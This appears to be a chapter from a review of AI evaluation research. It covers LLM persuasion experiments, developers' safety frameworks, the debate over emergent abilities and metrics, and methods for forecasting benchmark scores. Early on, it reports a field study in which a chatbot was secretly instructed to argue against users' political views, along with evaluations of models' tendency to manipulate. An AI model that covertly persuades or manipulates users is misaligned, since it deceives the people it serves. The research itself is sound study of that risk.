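The 2025 experiments measured opinions immediately after a conversation that people had been paid to start. The researchers contacted some participants again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. They did not observe how anyone voted, and they say it is unclear whether people would hold long political discussions with a model outside a study.

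The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer. After five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The study also measured behaviour by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

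A field experiment gives the best evidence about ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had the normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

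Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. Even then, 40 percent never saw it. But even among those who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The covert arguments were also much shorter than those in the open conversation. Users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

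This is a good reason not to treat results from paid conversations as forecasts of influence on an election. It leaves open what a company could do with a model trained for persuasion, because the covert chatbot had only a cautious instruction in its prompt.

A model's persuasiveness also depends on whether people think it is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economic policy. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent.

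### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Several developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

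That month OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives five criteria for tracking an ability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It does not explain which of them persuasion meets. OpenAI said only that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

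The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion, saying it had been one of the best parts of the original framework and was missing from similar ones at other companies. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change looked like a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to rely on terms of service, and said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

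The experiments give each side some support. Before releasing a model, a developer can use a well-established method to measure how well it persuades paid volunteers. Predicting how often users will have such conversations is much harder, and on that question Velez and colleagues' results favour monitoring after release. However, monitoring does not show in advance that a new version has become more persuasive. OpenAI announced its decision 19 days after the date of the GPT-4o version that Hackenburg and colleagues found to be 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor.

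Other developers have since added a related category, harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its framework in September 2025, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes it among its capability thresholds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a test that counts people who come to hold their original view more strongly and people who cross the midpoint of a 100-point scale to the model's side. It also measures changes in people's behavior and, separately, the model's tendency to manipulate.

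OpenAI has brought the subject back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers the use of models for influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and sets no risk levels for it, although it does for the other three categories in the document. It still considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with many of these risks than testing beforehand, so the tests of a new OpenAI model may not include a persuasion score.

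## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and the dispute over how they were scored

Among models with the same chat training, persuasiveness rose fairly steadily with pretraining compute, so tests on small models gave some idea of what larger ones would do. On some other benchmarks, every small model scores about as well as random guessing, and then a larger one does far better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases and defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

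### Flat scores followed by a jump

The table shows three of their examples, with training compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The arithmetic test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In Word in Context, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Benchmark | Models at or near chance | Models clearly above chance |
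|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-3 | Below 13 billion parameters | From 13 billion, or 2 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Arithmetic, LaMDA | Below 68 billion | From 68 billion, or 10²³ FLOPs |
| MMLU, three model families | About 10 billion or fewer, up to 10²² FLOPs | 70 to 280 billion, 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Word in Context | The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla, about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs | PaLM with 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

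Extrapolating from the smaller GPT-3 models would have badly underestimated the largest model's score on three-digit addition. A straight line through the scores of the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 1.5 percent for the largest model, and a power law predicts just under 4 percent, but it scored 80 percent. Multiple-choice tests give even less to extrapolate from, because a model just below the size needed to beat guessing and one a thousand times smaller both score about 25 percent on MMLU.

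GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test also misled people who reasoned from the objective. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be next-token training or a design that reads only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM later passed the test without any such change, when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

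A reviewer cannot assume that the size at which one model family starts to beat chance on a task also applies to another family. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training data with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into digits.

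"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also gives a reason to doubt its own examples of sudden jumps. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct answers could be hiding steady progress.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that doubt into a general explanation. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. A benchmark that requires an exact match gives credit only if all ten are right, which has probability

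p¹⁰

The table shows what happens as p rises.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token, in nats | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates three of its five errors, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 percentage points. The next improvement eliminates only one and a half errors but raises the score by 49 points. Because the loss per token is L = −ln p, the exact-match score for an answer of k tokens is e^(−kL). As the loss falls steadily, the score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The climb starts later for longer answers.

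Small tests make the flat part of the curve before a jump look flatter. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly has about an 82 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 200, which would give it the same score as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. They used the formula to predict the shape of the curves and tested those predictions on the GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's paid service, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples.

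Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Tests with many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

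These tests are good evidence that GPT-3's arithmetic improved before its scores did. But they covered only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they can't rule out a steep rise in that gap. Partial credit can also reward something other than the skill being tested. A model can often get the first digit of a sum right by estimating how large the sum is, even if it can't carry a one.

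### BIG-Bench and image models

Most of the reported jumps came from models that outsiders could not use, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed the published scores. They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities Wei had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule was exact match, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used these two rules.

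They also point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family that some would show a jump by chance.

To show that a scoring rule can create a jump, the researchers produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size. In another experiment, networks learned to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size. Accuracy appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

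The image experiments prove that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in it rules out real ones.

### A threshold in the loss

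The main experimental reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same training text, vocabulary and basic design. They plotted the models' scores on 12 benchmarks against next-token loss instead of model size.

Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a large one with the same loss. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the school word problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to climb.

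To test whether scoring had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This probability can rise gradually, but it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

They also used the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps in LaMDA's results disappear. For one question it is

Σ (yⱼ − qⱼ)²

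where qⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Suppose the four options are correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the others, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. The second model's score is half as large, though neither model has used the question.

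A Brier score can improve smoothly just because a model stops favouring one letter. In Du and colleagues' models, the score improved before the threshold but didn't get better than 0.75 until the loss fell below about 2.2. Du and colleagues reinterpreted the LaMDA results in the same way. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than an even guess on the four tasks shown.

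This is good evidence that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes, though Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, where answers have several tokens and the exact-match argument applies most directly. Their results also support the view that the training objective is informative, because loss predicted benchmark scores better than compute did within one family of models. However, models from separate training runs can, by chance, have similar losses but different abilities.

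A developer who knew the threshold could use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to cross it. But in 2020 nobody could have derived the threshold of 2.2 from the loss formula, and a developer finds it only after training a model that crosses it. The threshold also applies only to models with the same training text and vocabulary, because both affect the loss.

### Probability on the wrong options

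A year after the mirage paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified a reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even with smooth scoring. The study examined five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it gives each of the others 0.2, the correct option has the highest probability and the model gets the point. If it gives the remaining 0.6 to one wrong option, it gets no point. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, −ln 0.4, or 0.916 nats.

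The researchers measured how closely the model's score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the available options, as multiple-choice scoring does, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40 percent. Converting the result into right or wrong answers lowered that share further, while using the Brier score instead hardly changed it.

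Larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong options, since all are plausible replies to the question. For any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, and this variation does not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer.

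The finding weakens the earlier paper's recommendation to use smooth measures for forecasting. The smoothest measure here, the log probability of the correct answer, leaves out how probable the model finds each wrong option, so someone who forecasts it accurately may still not know which option the model will choose.

A flat average can also hide opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then improved. Performance on easy questions improved, dipped and then improved steadily. While the two groups move in opposite directions, their average may barely change. It rises quickly once both are improving.

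### Tasks that need every step right

Even where the scoring rule explains a jump, the jump may be what matters to a user. Someone adding up invoices can't use a five-digit total with one wrong digit, and a program that fails one of its tests may be useless. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a measure's smoothness matters less than whether it represents mastery of the task.

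Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what the exact-match formula implies for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct its mistakes, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

ln s / ln p

steps. With s at one half, a model that is right 99 percent of the time can manage about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent increases that to about 693. On a test of single steps this is an improvement of less than one percentage point, which a reviewer might dismiss.

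The formula wrongly assumes that accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had the plan and all the facts they needed, and most were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

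*h1* (2025) reports an even steeper decline on chained GSM8K problems. A model that solved 82.8 percent of single problems solved 35.1 percent of chains of two, 20.1 percent of chains of three and 6.7 percent of chains of four. If its chance of success had stayed the same at each step, it would have solved about 69, 57 and 47 percent, so applying the formula to its single-step accuracy would have greatly overestimated its performance on longer tasks.

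### Jumps during a single training run

More recent studies follow one model through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a family of small open models with saved copies from many points in training. In one task, a model reads a sequence, then reads it again without the last item, which it has to supply.

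The researchers measured the probability of the correct token, so no scoring threshold was involved. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, several attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to use, began to focus on the relevant places in the sequence. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model saved just before it recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the jump reflected a change inside the model.

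The experiment covered only a few simple tasks and models with at most 410 million parameters. Its jumps occurred during training, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition concerns model size. But larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, so comparing models of different sizes at the end of training could also show a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found sudden changes during training, which appeared in several continuous measures of a small model at the same time.

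Such jumps are compatible with a smooth loss curve. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, the average loss over all tokens can still fall steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula assumes that p, the chance of getting a token right, also rises smoothly on the task being tested, which a scaling law for the average loss does not guarantee.

When an ability appears also depends on how researchers test for it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model's knowledge of facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but needed 868,000 steps for multiple-choice questions with a negation. Someone who used only one of these tests could have badly misjudged when the model learned to use what it knew.

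### What researchers still dispute

Some jumps may come from differences in how much models were trained on material that resembles benchmark questions. Developers increasingly include such material in training, without including the questions themselves. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report that emergence largely vanishes after they adjust for this practice, even in cases that the choice of scoring rule cannot explain. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the research took place, accuracy on MMLU starts to rise at a much smaller model size after the adjustment.

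This offers another explanation for some thresholds, but it does not easily account for Du and colleagues' results, because their models all trained on the same mixture of text. It is also a reason for reviewers not to treat a score at chance as proof that a model lacks the underlying knowledge, since the model may just be unused to the format.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that scoring rules explain some but not all reported jumps. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour correspond to real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that a claim of emergence must specify the series of models, the test data and the scoring rule, because changing any of these can change the result.

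The dispute has mostly been about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers call any ability "emergent" if developers did not explicitly train for it, however gradually it appears. In that sense, GPT-3's arithmetic was emergent even if the edit distance between its answers and the correct ones fell smoothly from the smallest model to the largest. Researchers had to think of testing addition to find that smooth curve, because the next-token objective does not specify which abilities to test.

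If a reviewer has thought to test for an ability, a large test with partial credit can detect progress that an exact-match score would miss. The reviewer still cannot tell from a small model's improvement when a larger model will succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes one attempt to forecast this while scores are still flat.

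## Forecasting a model's test scores before it is trained

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast some of its results from much smaller models. A training run of that size was too expensive to repeat with different settings. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of the model's final loss and coding scores, and a task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend seen in smaller models.

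### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

For the loss, OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to their results. Here C is training compute, c is the level at which the loss flattens out, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to the curve.

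OpenAI also wanted to forecast something closer to an ability, and chose HumanEval, the set of short Python problems that its researchers had written for Codex. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the formula

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where a problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left side is 2.30 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10 percent, and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase it is 0.29, which corresponds to a pass rate of 75 percent.

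The formula can't be used if a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

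OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. They show that a developer can predict how much more reliably a large model will solve problems that small models sometimes solve. They do not cover problems that the small models never solved, which would matter most to a reviewer looking for new abilities.

### A falling trend that reversed

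Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize contest collected such tasks, including hindsight neglect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in this task, the model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet, based on the bet's expected value rather than how it turned out.

A bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $50 has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −$85. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, even if the player wins. The solved examples in the prompt are misleading because in all of them good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could answer every example correctly by checking only whether the player won.

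OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Extending the earlier trend would have produced a forecast of a lower score for GPT-4. Later models have kept the improvement. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports near-perfect scores for most of the reasoning models tested, however long they reasoned.

The training objective also would not have shown which rule a model would follow. Next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing the pattern in its prompt, and the examples fit both judging by expected value and judging by outcome.

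### From compute to loss to score

Many later forecasts use two steps. Developers first predict, from compute, the loss a model will have on the correct answers to a benchmark. They then convert that loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula for the conversion:

score ≈ a × σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L is the loss on the benchmark's own questions, and l₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. On a multiple-choice test, c is the score from guessing and a is the largest possible gain above that score. The steepness b is negative because a lower loss gives a higher score.

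Meta used this method for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained small models on between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs and used them to relate compute to loss on the correct answers. It then fitted the S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using both these models and its older Llama 2 models. The resulting forecast only slightly underestimated the score of a 405-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, the set of science questions. That model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small runs.

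The Llama 2 models mattered because small models cover only the flat start of the curve. Suppose a four-option test has a = 0.75, b = −10, c = 0.25 and l₀ = 0.8. Lowering the loss from 1.20 to 1.15 nats raises the score from 26.3 to 27.2 percent, a change that could easily go undetected on a short test. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the score from 62.5 to 71.7 percent. A developer with only the small models would have to guess where the curve turns upwards and how steeply.

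Meta filled in the rest with more capable models, although it had trained them on different data with a different vocabulary. A developer forecasting an ability that no existing model has could not do this. Meta's paper also shows the result for only one benchmark, so it is poor evidence of how often the method works.

### How often the trend holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked a larger sample. They went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and asked how many followed a simple curve,

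y = a × exp(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task and x is the model's loss on a general validation text. If the formula holds, the scores form a straight line when plotted against exp(cx), and a forecaster can extend the line to larger models.

The fit was close for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On some of the other 28, scores fell as models got larger, or rose and then fell. Others showed no trend, a very noisy trend or a sudden jump.

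Changing the text used to measure loss altered the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, both groups fell on the same curve when scores were plotted against loss on C4. When scores were plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the same switch changed which training collection looked better.

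They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, with the loss measured on the same text. On three of the tasks, the two groups' models showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together.

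The 39 percent figure counts only the tasks that fit one formula, so the others could still be forecast in some other way. A task with a sudden jump, for example, may fit an S-shaped curve. Loss on general text is also a cruder guide than loss on the benchmark's answers, which Meta used. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make forecasts more reliable, and that the two sets of data they examined may share biases. Still, their result means that a successful forecast on one benchmark is weak evidence that a forecast on another will succeed.

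### Loss on expert solutions

Researchers can make a model's predictions much more useful for forecasting its test scores by changing the text on which they measure those predictions. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the true order. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

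Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web pages gave an average correlation of 0.36. The researchers then ran each model on solutions to the benchmark problems written by three stronger models, and recorded its predictions at every token. They calculated 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the model's top choice matched the solution and how uncertain the model was. A weighted combination of the measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights.

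When they allowed themselves only one measure, they most often chose agreement with the solution on rare tokens. The average loss gives these tokens almost no weight, just as it gives almost no weight to a single digit among 100,000 tokens.

Patel and colleagues also used earlier saved copies of a model to forecast its scores later in training. Their measures gave roughly half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold increase in compute.

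These measures come from the same next-token probabilities as the training loss, which supports the view that good prediction and ability are closely related. But the researchers first had to obtain worked solutions, and they also needed the models' scores on other benchmarks to choose the weights.

### Fine-tuning small models

When all the available models score at chance, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, by Charlie Snell and three colleagues at Berkeley, addresses this by training weak models further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that are only given a few examples in their prompt, and training on more examples raises that loss further.

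Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat up to a threshold and rising in a straight line after it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the threshold, A is the slope after it, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They found that the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + E₀

where k, α and E₀ are fitted constants. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted both formulas together, and then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will start to do the task without fine-tuning.

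They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

They then removed the more advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU, the set of exam questions, they could forecast the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to cross it. The factor was 3.9 for the GSM8K word problems, but only 2.3 for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

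Snell and colleagues say that this falls far short of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast. However, OpenAI's forecast was easier to make because its small models could already solve the problems occasionally.

An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. The researchers also forecast when Llama 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16 percent. Their best estimate was that this would require a loss 0.15 nats lower, which they translated into about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would change the estimated size by a factor of two or more. They could not check the forecast because they had no larger Llama 2 model.

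The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would also have produced, or it may draw out an ability the weak model already has. If the weak model already has the ability, a determined user could also draw it out by fine-tuning.

### Hints that make a benchmark easier

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November, leave the model unchanged and make the test easier. They give each model some help with every problem, vary the amount, and use the results to forecast how a larger model will do with no help.

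The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. The researchers tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, and H is the share shown.
- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution with some words hidden at random, and H is the share left visible.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Before they become probabilities, a model's preferences among tokens are raw scores called logits. The researchers add H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

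Even very weak models improved smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers then fitted a single formula to the results for all the small models at all hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

In this formula, C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters for model families where only the parameter counts are suitable. F is the floor, or the score of models that can't do the task. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve, and the three β values set its position and steepness.

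The formula includes compute and help as terms in one sum. Suppose β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6. Raising H by 0.5 adds 3 to the sum, as does raising C by 2, which means a hundredfold increase in compute. A small model with that hint should therefore score about as well as a model with 100 times its compute and no hint. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

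Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their most detailed test on Marin's Delphi models, using GSM8K. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5 and 2 percent. They applied logit mixing to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the score of the largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Marin had forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.2 percent, so a model's loss can be forecast very accurately even when the forecast of its GSM8K score is poor.

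Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, on GSM8K, AIME and a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The standard method can be far off when the small models all score near zero, because many different curves fit equally well. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it forecast nearly 100 percent on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12 percent. The average of the forecasts based on truncation and masking was off by 3 points.

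These tests used models that already existed. The researchers kept the large models' scores out of each forecast, but they chose the formula after seeing how those models behaved. A forecast registered before training, like OpenAI's, would be a harder test.

The method also needs more small models than developers usually train. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained additional Delphi models so they could average three runs with different random seeds at each level of compute below the largest. Forecasts from nine different sets of small models then had an average error of 3.3 points. The average error was 10.2 points when they used only the original runs, which mostly included just one run per level of compute.

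Every kind of hint depends on knowing how to solve the problem. GSM8K came with worked solutions, and the teacher for logit mixing was a Llama model with the full solution in its prompt. When the researchers used teachers from the post-trained families, the teachers' answers tended to mention the hint, and the forecasts were poor. The researchers expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve, because there will be fewer problems that models can't solve but for which people can supply a verified, readable solution.

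### Ranking base models as future coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a program over many steps. Most base models can't do this because they have not learned to call the tools in the required format, but developers still have to decide which base model is worth the cost of post-training.

In *Before They Can Solve* (October 2026), Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA give the base model most of a successful attempt and test it at the decisive step, where the problem gets solved. They record stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fixing software bugs, then replay each recording and run the project's tests after every edit. The decisive step is the one after which the tests first pass. For example, if an agent edits the code at steps 7 and 9 and the tests pass only after step 9, then step 9 is decisive.

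The base model sees everything up to that step. The researchers then measure one of three things:

- how probable the model finds the recorded edit
- how often it picks that edit over others that failed the tests
- how often at least one of its own K attempts passes the tests

They compared the results for ten base models with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects. The rank correlations were 0.964 for the probability of the recorded edit, 0.903 for the multiple-choice test, and 0.988 for the model's own attempts with K = 16. With ten models and no ties, a correlation of 0.988 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models.

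HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.394 with the same final results. OpenAI had shown in 2023 that scores on this benchmark can be forecast, but among these ten base models, a high score did not indicate that a model would become a good agent. RepoBench, which tests code completion across several files, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.830.

Ten models are a small sample, and the exact figures depend on the settings. When the researchers raised K from 16 to 32, the figure fell from 0.988 to 0.906, as the best models approached the maximum score and two of them tied. The post-trained versions also came from different companies, which used different methods. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave three of the base models identical further training, and their final order matched the forecast.

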